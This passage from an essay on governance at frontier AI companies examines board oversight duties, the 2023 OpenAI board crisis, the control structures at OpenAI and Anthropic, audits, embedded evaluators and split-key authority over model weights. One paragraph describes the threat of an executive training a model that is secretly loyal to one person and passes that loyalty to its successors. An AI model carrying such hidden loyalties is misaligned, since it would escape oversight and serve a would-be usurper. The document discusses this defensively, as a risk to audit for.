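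| Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) | Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people | Let the claim proceed | The board itself needs a system for following the company's most critical risk |
| Boeing (2021) | Two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people | Let the claim against the directors proceed | Occasional safety updates from managers are not such a system |
| McDonald's (2023) | The head of human resources allegedly ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment | Ruled that he owed an oversight duty | Officers have the duty too, within their own areas |

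Under Stone, directors can breach the duty by failing to set up any reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. Carelessness isn't enough. The court classed a breach as disloyalty, so Delaware companies can't exempt their directors from paying damages for it, as they can for carelessness.

Blue Bell had safety manuals, and government inspectors visited its plants. Its managers had received test results showing listeria, a dangerous bacterium. But the board's minutes did not show that anyone had passed these results on, and the board had no committee or regular agenda item for food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the managers' own procedures could not make up for these gaps. By the same reasoning, an AI company's directors would be unwise to rely on having a safety team if nobody regularly tells them what it finds.

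These decisions encourage boards to create safety committees and keep good minutes. They offer less protection against a chief executive who lies to the committee. Directors who received regular, reassuring but false reports would have had a reporting system and no reason to think it was failing, so shareholders who sued them would probably lose.

The McDonald's decision helps more with this problem because it requires officers, who know more than the board, to report serious warning signs in their area to their superiors and sometimes to the board. A head of safety who learned that the chief executive had hidden a test result could cite that duty as a reason to go directly to the directors. The decision concerned the company's human resources chief. Weeks later, the same judge dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded once they learned of the harassment.

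Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, so they must first explain why the board shouldn't decide whether to sue. Before the court lets them question witnesses, they usually need specific facts showing that at least half the directors could not judge the matter impartially. Most of these facts come from minutes and board papers, which shareholders with a proper purpose can inspect. In 2025 Delaware generally limited such inspections to formal records. If an executive misled a director over the phone, those records may not show it.

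Judges dismissed almost all claims of this kind in the two decades after Caremark. In the little over two years after Marchand, claims against directors of Clovis Oncology, Kandi Technologies, AmerisourceBergen and Boeing survived dismissal. That is a real change, but these are still only a handful of cases, and claims that survive dismissal usually settle. Boeing's case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid.

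The duty is much stronger when the company has broken the law. Delaware doesn't let directors choose profitable lawbreaking, but it gives them wide freedom to take commercial risks, including foolish ones. In 2009 a judge dismissed most of a suit that blamed Citigroup's directors for ignoring signs of the mortgage crisis. In 2022 another judge dismissed a claim that SolarWinds' directors had neglected security before hackers used the company's software to break into its customers' systems. The shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law or that the directors acted in bad faith.

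An AI company's directors would therefore face some legal risk if they ignored evidence that executives were breaching a framework that California's SB 53 makes binding. They would face very little risk if they approved a weaker framework after a proper discussion, no matter how dangerous the change. Shareholders who sued would also have to show that the company was harmed, and a reckless release may make the company money while endangering other people.

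### Whether independent directors reduce fraud

Regulators often respond to scandals by requiring more independent directors, who don't work for the company or have other close ties to it. The evidence that this reduces fraud is mixed. In 1996, Mark Beasley compared 75 companies that had committed accounting fraud with 75 that had not, and found that those without fraud had a larger share of outside directors. Having an audit committee made no significant difference.

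In 2005, Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha compared 159 companies that had corrected their published earnings with 159 similar companies that had not. They found no link between corrections and the independence of the board or its audit committee. Corrections were less common where an independent director had financial expertise, and more common where the chief executive belonged to the founding family. Companies may also correct earnings after honest mistakes, so the study is only partly about fraud. Still, a director who understands the subject seems more useful than one who is only independent. At an AI company, that probably means a director who can question test results.

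The usual definition of independence also overlooks who chose the director. *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (Khanna, Kim and Lu, 2015) found that companies were more likely to commit fraud, and less likely to get caught, when the chief executive had appointed more of their top executives and directors. Ties from past jobs, schools or social organisations had no significant effect. Directors appointed by the chief executive may therefore be worse monitors than directors who merely worked or studied with them.

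In the same research, a chief executive who had appointed all four of the other top executives was 30 percent less likely to lose the job once fraud came to light than one who had appointed none, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2013). If appointments reduced the chance of any personal punishment by the same proportion, that chance would fall from 0.3 to 0.21 in the earlier example of an executive who gains $10 million. The penalty needed to deter the violation would then rise from $101 million to about $144 million. This calculation leaves out the lower chance of detection, which would raise the penalty further.

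Khanna and Kim reported in a 2011 draft that ordinary safeguards did not seem to offset these ties. However, their sample covers listed companies from 1996 to 2006. Long-serving chief executives also have more appointees and more time to commit fraud. Researchers can adjust for length of service, but they can't assign appointees at random. They also need a model to separate committing fraud from getting caught.

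Chidambaran, Kedia and Prabhala (2010), in *CEO-Director Connections and Corporate Fraud*, also found a significant relation between fraud and a chief executive's connections to the board, using SEC cases from 2000 to 2006. They found that the relation depended on where the connection came from, so a simple count of a chief executive's connections is a poor measure of risk. For founders, appointments are more worrying than other ties, because a founder who has run a company since it opened has usually appointed, or helped to appoint, nearly everyone at the top of it.

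### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. They ran the nonprofit that controlled the business, and their duty was to its mission rather than to investors, so they had unusual formal freedom to act. Four days later, Altman was set to return and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

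OpenAI's board complained about the information it received. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes on several occasions.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four, wrote a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would make the discussions disappear. He also acknowledged relying on some second-hand accounts that he had not checked.

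The directors therefore learned what they knew from senior subordinates who went around the chief executive, which is the route compliance experts recommend. But those subordinates did not keep supporting the board. According to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which draws on the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, Murati was the first to sign an open letter from staff demanding Altman's return, and Sutskever, who had told Altman that he was fired, also signed.

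More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees eventually signed the letter threatening to leave. The threat was credible because Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale at risk. The directors gave few details of what he had done, so employees had only a vague accusation to weigh against the large sums they could lose.

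The board's legal right to dismiss Altman made little difference. It could have kept him out, but it might then have controlled a company with almost no staff. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, write that the attempt to remove him nearly destroyed OpenAI and its investors. They add that it also defeated the directors' own purpose, because several safety-minded researchers later left to start possible competitors.

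OpenAI's new board had the law firm WilmerHale review the episode. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, but not the full report. The firm found that a breakdown in trust had led to Altman's dismissal, rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It concluded that the previous directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also criticised them for moving quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or letting him respond.

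Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because of the safety mission. That motive is closely related to distrust of the chief executive, since directors who can't trust a chief executive's account of the company also can't trust what that person tells them about safety.

If the directors had moved more slowly, consulting Microsoft, lining up a successor and commissioning an inquiry, they would probably have had a stronger case and more allies. But each person they consulted could have warned Altman, who would then have had weeks instead of days to organise resistance.

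### OpenAI's two boards

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the change, subject to conditions set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

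Only the foundation may appoint the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but may not be a director. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors.

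These powers are substantial, but the foundation and company boards have mostly the same members. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists Altman and every other foundation director except Kolter as members of the company's board too. In September 2026, the foundation appointed a second director who is not on the company's board, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He also joined the safety committee. If financial expertise makes directors useful against false accounts, Christiano's alignment expertise may make his appointment matter more than another independent businessperson's would.

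Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that opposed the original plan, worries about the overlap between the boards. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), it argues that the foundation's power to fire directors would mean little if people on both boards came to put the company first. The foundation's large financial stake in growth could also make it reluctant to slow a launch. It held 26 percent of the company at the restructuring and will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

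Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At the company's founding, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of the shares, and employees and other investors held 47 percent. If each share carries one vote, these shareholders have 74 percent between them and would need about nine-tenths of their own votes to reach two-thirds. Investors would therefore find it hard to remove safety-minded directors without the foundation's support, and they couldn't do it without Microsoft.

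Suppose Altman misled the safety committee about a model. Kolter would receive everything the company's board regularly receives, plus anything else the board gets about safety, but Altman's staff would have prepared most of it. A less noticed condition requires the company to give the foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees. If they disagree about what the foundation needs, the foundation's board decides. A committee with a few technical staff of its own could use this access to question researchers directly instead of relying on material from Altman's staff.

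OpenAI has not published a September 2024 document that sets out some of the committee's powers. Under OpenAI's framework, Altman or someone he designates makes the initial decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee can object only if it knows enough to do so.

If the directors tried to dismiss Altman again, they would probably face the same opposition from employees and investors as in 2023. But the attorneys general can now take foundation directors to court for neglecting the mission, and a director under pressure to give in could point to that risk. The conditions set by the attorneys general may not last. One critic told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked for looser ones to make a share sale easier.

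### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic gives the decisive power over its board to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic describes five trustees who are insulated from any financial interest in the company. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its shares began trading on 19 November, the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders own, through a joint company, a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

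The trust can't itself dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to persuade a majority of the seven directors to do it, or replace directors until a majority agreed. The trust elects four of the seven, but its control over one of those four seats is limited, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and put the question to Anthropic's employees.

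The trust therefore fills three seats freely, the founders control three, and the employees may have the final say on one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In a dispute over Amodei, Anthropic's staff could have a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used informally in 2023. They might use it differently, since many joined because of the company's focus on safety. But they also own shares that could lose much of their value in a leadership crisis.

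One of the seven seats on Anthropic's board was empty in late October. The seat was the trust's to fill, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong about the arrangements before the share sale. The trust had then chosen three of the six sitting directors, and the charter let Amodei, as chief executive, break ties. Even if all three had wanted to remove him, they would have needed a vote from him, his sister Daniela or an investor's representative. The trust could give its appointees a majority by filling the seat.

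*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two limits on the founders' control. If most of them can't agree, their special share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The special share also lapses after the joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust's influence should grow as founders leave.

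The trustees depend heavily on the company for information. They receive advance notice of certain key actions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 account by the company's outside lawyers. But under the safety policy they normally learn of a release decision after the chief executive has made it. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to leave such decisions to the board. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped to choose the first trustees, though trustees now choose their own successors. Khanna and colleagues found this sort of tie troubling in companies.

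Investors may also be able to end the trust. Fried and Reiter describe a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of shareholders dismiss the trustees, but the full terms aren't public and their paper predates the share sale. If the founders' 50.1 percent counts in such a vote, the other shareholders couldn't dismiss the trustees without the founders' support.

Fried and Reiter defend the switch because they think people who answer to nobody can do too much as well as too little. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would end sales through the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed, then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the directors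 wanted.

The warning is worth taking seriously, but it rests on two companies, and Fried and Reiter don't claim to know whether such directors are good for society at an AI company. Shareholders' power to dismiss trustees protects investors if the trustees are mistaken, but it also protects a chief executive whom the trustees are right to oppose. Trustees who know they can be dismissed may hesitate to back a costly delay.

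### Founders who hold most of the votes

Meta and xAI have no body like the foundation or the trust. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61 percent of Meta's votes but a much smaller share of its equity, because his shares carry ten votes each. Meta's directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them.

The oversight duty still applies to directors in this position. Shareholders accused Zuckerberg and other Facebook directors of letting the company violate a Federal Trade Commission privacy order. The case survived a motion to dismiss and settled for $190 million in July 2025, on the second day of trial. It fits the pattern of the Delaware cases because it concerned a breach of a legal order. The settlement did not change Zuckerberg's control of the company.

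Elon Musk's xAI became part of his company SpaceX in February 2026. Musk holds a majority of SpaceX's votes. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Texas lets some companies set a minimum stake, as high as 3 percent of the shares, that shareholders must own before they can sue directors on the company's behalf.

| Company | Who could remove the leader | What they would know | Who could resist |
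|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, whose members the foundation can replace | Board papers, plus anything the foundation learns from staff it asks to see | Employees, Microsoft and other investors |
| Anthropic | Four of seven directors, if the trust can get four who agree | Board papers, safety reports and advance notice of some actions | The founders, and the employees if the contested seat goes to a vote |
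| Meta | The board in law, but only with Zuckerberg's acceptance in practice | Mainly what managers report | Zuckerberg, with his own votes |
| xAI | SpaceX's board in law, but only with Musk's acceptance in practice | Mainly what managers report | Musk, with his own votes |

Founders defend this kind of control by arguing that it lets them ignore investors who want quick profits. The same control would help a founder delay a dangerous model or release one. If the founder chose to release it, the other directors could do little except resign and explain why in public.

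Stock markets are unlikely to make founders give up their votes. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. These figures cover only shareholder returns and don't measure harm to others.

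## Audits and outside checks that do not depend on the chief executive

Since boards depend so heavily on the chief executive's staff for information, they need other checks to rely on. To be of use against a senior insider, a check has to keep working when that person wants it to stop. Four questions give a rough idea of whether it will:

- Who appoints the people who run it, and who can dismiss them?
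- Who pays them?
- What can they see without asking permission?
- Whom can they tell?

Siemens' compliance office did badly on all four. The executives it was supposed to watch controlled its budget and its staff's careers, it had no reliable list of consulting agreements, and its warnings went to the same executives. But a check can fail because of one bad answer. Supermicro's auditors were free to report what they found in the buyer's warehouse, but according to prosecutors they found only replicas.

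### An auditor who works for the board

The board hires and dismisses the head of internal audit, so the chief executive does not control that appointment. Internal audit also gives directors a source of information other than the executives. According to Schuett, a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how reliable that assessment is.

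Schuett proposes that internal auditors at AI companies question the safety tests themselves. The people who build a model often run the tests during training, and they have strong incentives to play down a worrying result. They may also never have tested for some abilities. Auditors could look at how the company chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations.

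Internal auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework, by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents. This check matters because a pause costs so much that everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Schuett adds that internal audit could take whistleblowers' reports. An engineer whose research lead has threatened to fire them could then go to someone outside the lead's chain of command instead of taking company secrets to an outsider, as OpenAI suspected its three dismissed researchers of doing.

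Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, turn this case into a set of design choices. They divide the work into three levels:

| Level | What auditors examine | What they would miss by looking only at this level | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether dangerous-capability tests and filters on harmful answers work | Theft of the model weights | High, and findings go out of date quickly |
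| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and responses to incidents | How dangerous the model is, and whether releasing it was right | Medium |
| Governance | Who may approve a release, how objections reach the board, and who can override a control | Whether the technical controls work | Low, and findings stay valid longest |

The governance level costs the least to audit and is the most relevant to senior insiders. Auditors would trace who approved a release, who objected and whether anyone used rank to skip a step. But Gomez and colleagues warn that well-documented oversight can hide technical failure. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident-response procedures in 2017, but hackers broke in through a known weakness it had not fixed. Auditors who compare release approvals with access logs and test results are more likely to catch an executive evading controls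 than auditors who only read meeting minutes.

Choosing between in-house and outside auditors involves a trade-off between secrecy and credibility. In-house auditors know the company's systems and can work inside its security perimeter, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An auditor recruited from the safety team might also have to examine controls they had designed, so Gomez and colleagues suggest a waiting period. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, but it needs access to the company's secrets, and it has a conflict of interest if it also sells consulting to the company. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

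Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The most sensitive material could then stay with internal auditors, or even with the head of audit alone. Restricting it to the head of audit is sensible for security, but it would leave only one auditor able to contradict the chief executive on the most important evidence. Giving a deputy the same access would make the head of audit harder to pressure.

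Companies usually audit even their riskiest areas only once a year, which can be too infrequent. By 2025 Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300, so an audit of its procedures could have gone out of date within months. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest adding automated checks of logs and rapid six-to-eight-week reviews after events such as a release without the required safety approval. Rapid reviews are also harder for a senior insider to prepare for than an audit held at the same time every year.

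An audit's value depends on how much the auditors can see. Under professional standards, internal auditors should have unrestricted access to records, systems and staff, but anyone who can open the model weights could also steal them. Companies can reduce the risk by having auditors work in isolated rooms, for limited periods and under monitoring. If auditors still can't see enough, the standards require them to state that they can offer only "limited assurance". Directors should treat that phrase as a warning, especially if the missing evidence concerns a project the chief executive cares about.

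### How executives capture internal audit

Schuett warns that "senior management often finds informal ways to exercise influence" over internal auditors. Without ordering anyone to suppress a finding, a chief executive can argue for a smaller audit budget, answer requests slowly, or hint that the head of audit could be promoted to finance chief. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, so a chief executive could also find a plausible objection to almost any candidate.

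Internal audit also can't be more independent than the board it reports to. A damning audit at Meta would go to directors whom Mark Zuckerberg can replace. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, an audit report might have given them better evidence than second-hand accounts to show employees and Microsoft. However, Schuett thinks it is hard to tell whether internal audit would have changed anything.

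He would keep internal audit despite the danger of capture. He recommends adding outside auditors and independent testers, and eventually a legal requirement, because companies shouldn't grade their own work. But outside auditors can be captured too, and there is much better evidence about how that happens than there is for internal audit.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a randomised trial of a different arrangement.

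The trial covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers left 240 under the usual system and moved the other 233 to a new one with three main changes:

- **Random assignment.** Plants no longer chose their auditors, so they couldn't reward a lenient one with more work.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund, whatever they found.
- **Back-checks.** Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.

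In the second year, auditors under the new system also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from the system rather than from more honest auditors.

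Plants under the new system also responded to the more honest reports. They cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The worst polluters may have cut the most because the regulator could close a plant and tended to reserve its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The changes probably reinforced each other. An auditor gains from a false report only if:

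*reward for a false report > probability of a back-check × loss if a back-check exposes it*

Suppose back-checks cover one audit in five and always expose a false reading. A false report that earns the auditor $1,000 is then worthwhile unless exposure costs the auditor more than $5,000. Random assignment and central payment reduce the gain from a false report, because the plant can no longer offer repeat business. Back-checks increase the expected penalty, which also helps against an auditor who takes a bribe.

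The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI. Gujarat had a numerical limit, a standard way to measure emissions and a regulator with the power to punish. Two competent teams of AI auditors might honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and auditors can test only the models they know about.

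Even so, the trial is strong evidence against letting a company choose and pay its own auditor. The auditors in Gujarat were separate firms with professional reputations, and they still hid most violations from the regulator. An AI evaluator that hopes for another contract, or for early access to the next model, has a similar reason to be lenient.

AI companies could copy the design by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body assign evaluators at random. A second team would then repeat some of the tests. Repeating tests is in one respect easier with a model than with a chimney, because a stored copy doesn't change and the second team can confirm from its digital fingerprint that it has the same one. The main obstacle is that few groups can do the work. If only four are qualified, random assignment won't make evaluators much more independent of the companies, since each group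 will soon be assigned to the same companies again.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's Sam Altman called such access "a great idea", according to Koch. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these embedded evaluators could observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release, talk to employees, verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.

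Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR has since started work. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. The team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The arrangement's main strength is that its evaluators can see more than ordinary outside testers, who receive a finished model and whatever documents the company sends. An evaluator who sits near the researchers may hear that a training run isn't what its description suggests, which makes it harder for a research director to mislead reviewers. But most employees can't read the chief executive's messages, so employee-level access may not expose what the chief executive is hiding. The arrangement also depends on staff being willing to talk, and they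 may be less willing now that OpenAI has dismissed METR's technical contact, two days after publicly promising to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic's arrangements for appointing and paying evaluators are weaker. The company chooses its own evaluators and acknowledges there is no settled way to fund them. Its criteria rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

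The consulting firm Accenture, its other main partner, may find the second condition difficult. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, though that does not mean Anthropic is paying Accenture a billion dollars. Accenture is large enough to survive a quarrel with Anthropic, but it earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer. The team that does the evaluations may have even more to lose from a quarrel.

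Anthropic can also require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. This is reasonable because a detailed report could help someone build a weapon or steal a model, but a chief executive could use the same power to hide an embarrassing result. Anthropic could reduce this risk by letting METR disclose how much it had redacted and show the full text to the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

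Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from a financial audit.

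Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges is right that the two differ, because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't remove its supervisors. Where banks pay for their own supervision, the fees are compulsory.

An arrangement that a company can revoke still has some value. If Anthropic expelled METR mid-investigation, METR could announce it, and directors, employees and investors would want an explanation. That might well deter a chief executive with something moderately embarrassing to hide. It would do less to deter one who was willing to accept a week of bad headlines, and even less to prevent gradual pressure on METR, such as slower answers and fewer invitations to meetings.

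### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

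1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company acts on them.

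This is close to the three lines model with an outside auditor added. It would be an improvement at the many companies whose safety frameworks don't provide for internal audit. The fourth layer may be the most valuable, because a committee that hears from both internal and external auditors can compare their reports with what the chief executive tells it.

But compliance with the accord is voluntary. Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks saw the companies as "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

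The four layers also don't specify who selects and pays the external auditor. A company could satisfy the third layer by hiring a friendly firm, as the plants in Gujarat did. The accord could still have some indirect legal force. If a company falsely told the public that it was following the accord, a state could accuse it of misleading people, as California has accused OpenAI.

The American government also tests some models itself. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate new models before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). The company doesn't control the appointment or pay of government testers. But they need the company's agreement to get access, and a test before release may come too late if the company has already used the model internally for months.

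### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

A law could take the decision to admit evaluators away from the chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the general pace of development. Under such a law, a chief executive who expelled an evaluator would be acting illegally, and the evaluator could report the expulsion to an authority.

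Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", the term for regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. The accusation covers two different dangers.

One problem is that expensive rules protect large companies from smaller rivals. Anthropic's planned investment in evaluation averages at least $200 million a year, which few start-ups could match. Lawmakers could limit this problem by exempting developers below a certain revenue, as California's SB 53 does for its strictest duties. But an exemption would not help a rival just above the threshold, and a small company with a dangerous model would go unwatched.

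The other danger is that the industry shapes its own inspectors. Anthropic is choosing the first embedded evaluators, helping to build the capacity to train more, and proposing the law that would require them. If Congress adopted whatever arrangements existed when it legislated, it would make the weaknesses of the voluntary system permanent. Karpf (2026) raised a similar objection to Amodei's September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow.

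Sacks and Karpf object from opposite directions, since Sacks welcomed self-regulation in September and Karpf distrusts it. Neither objection shows that evaluators inside AI companies are a bad idea. Both are easier to answer if a public body selects the evaluators and a compulsory levy pays for them. The table compares that hypothetical arrangement with the checks that companies have or could soon have:

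| Check | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it can see without permission | Whom it can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety reviewers | Management | The company | Whatever management lets them see | Executives, and sometimes the board |
| Internal audit | The board | The company, ideally from a budget the board sets | In principle everything | The board |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic | No settled system | Roughly what an employee can see, until Anthropic ends the access | The public, apart from redacted findings |
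| Government tests before release | The government | The government | Only what the agreement covers | Other officials |
| Evaluators assigned by lot under a law | A public body | All large developers, through a levy | Whatever the law specifies | The public body, and the public where it is safe |

Government inspection, the last row, also has weaknesses. A president friendly with a chief executive could appoint lenient officials, and a hostile one could use inspections to punish a company. Government evaluators would also hold secrets that foreign spies want. Keeping internal audit as well would make it harder for one person to control every check.

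### Splitting the authority to act

Auditors and evaluators mostly find problems after they have happened, which is too late if someone has already copied the model weights. Split authority can prevent the act by ensuring that nobody, whatever their rank, can complete a dangerous action alone. The rule should cover at least releasing or copying the weights, changing how a model is trained, and disabling the logs, because someone who can disable the logs can hide the other actions.

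Audits should cover training because a chief executive could have AI systems build a new model that is secretly loyal to one person, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors. The research group Forethought describes this danger in *AI-enabled coups*, a short version of its paper on illegal seizures of power. Forethought recommends that AI companies audit models, training data and code for such loyalties. It also recommends security against unauthorised use of the most powerful models, and says this security "should be robust against senior executives".

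Cryptography can enforce part of this. The company can encrypt its stored weights and divide the key among several people. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), Adi Shamir showed how to divide a key so that any *k* of *n* holders can rebuild it, while *k* − 1 of them learn nothing about it. When two holders are needed, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets one other point on the line. Two points are enough to draw the line, but any number of lines pass through one point, so a single holder can't work out the secret.

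Encryption protects a model only while it is stored, because computers have to decrypt the model to run it. The machines that run and train models also need protection, such as a rule that they run only software several people have approved.

Requiring more approvals makes improper requests harder but can also delay honest ones. Suppose a chief executive makes an improper request to every holder, and each gives in with a probability of 30 percent. For an ordinary request, each holder is available and agrees with a probability of 90 percent. If they decide independently, the results are:

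| Approvals needed | Improper request succeeds | Ordinary request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 30% | 90% |
| 2 of 2 | 9% | 81% |
| 2 of 3 | 22% | 97% |
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 92% |

Requiring four of five approvals does better in both columns than relying on one person. The probabilities are invented, but they show that a company with enough holders can get more security without making ordinary work much harder. Any holder who refuses a request can also attest that it was made.

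As with witnesses, the benefit of requiring several approvals disappears if shared fear leads everyone to make the same decision. If five vice presidents always gave in together, the improper request would succeed 30 percent of the time even if all five had to approve it. A company could instead give shares of the key to the head of internal audit, a director, a trustee and someone at an outside organisation. Replacing a holder should require the same approvals as using the key, because otherwise the chief executive could appoint more compliant holders.

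Split authority does little against deception, because a research director who lies convincingly to every approver will still get their approval in good faith. Split authority also doesn't stop a board from weakening a safety framework by a proper vote.

Requiring several signatures also causes delays, which matter most in an emergency. If hackers are copying the weights, security staff can't wait for four people to sign. Companies can let any authorised person stop an activity but require several to restart it. Mistaken or malicious stoppages would then cause delays, but these are usually easier to repair than a theft.

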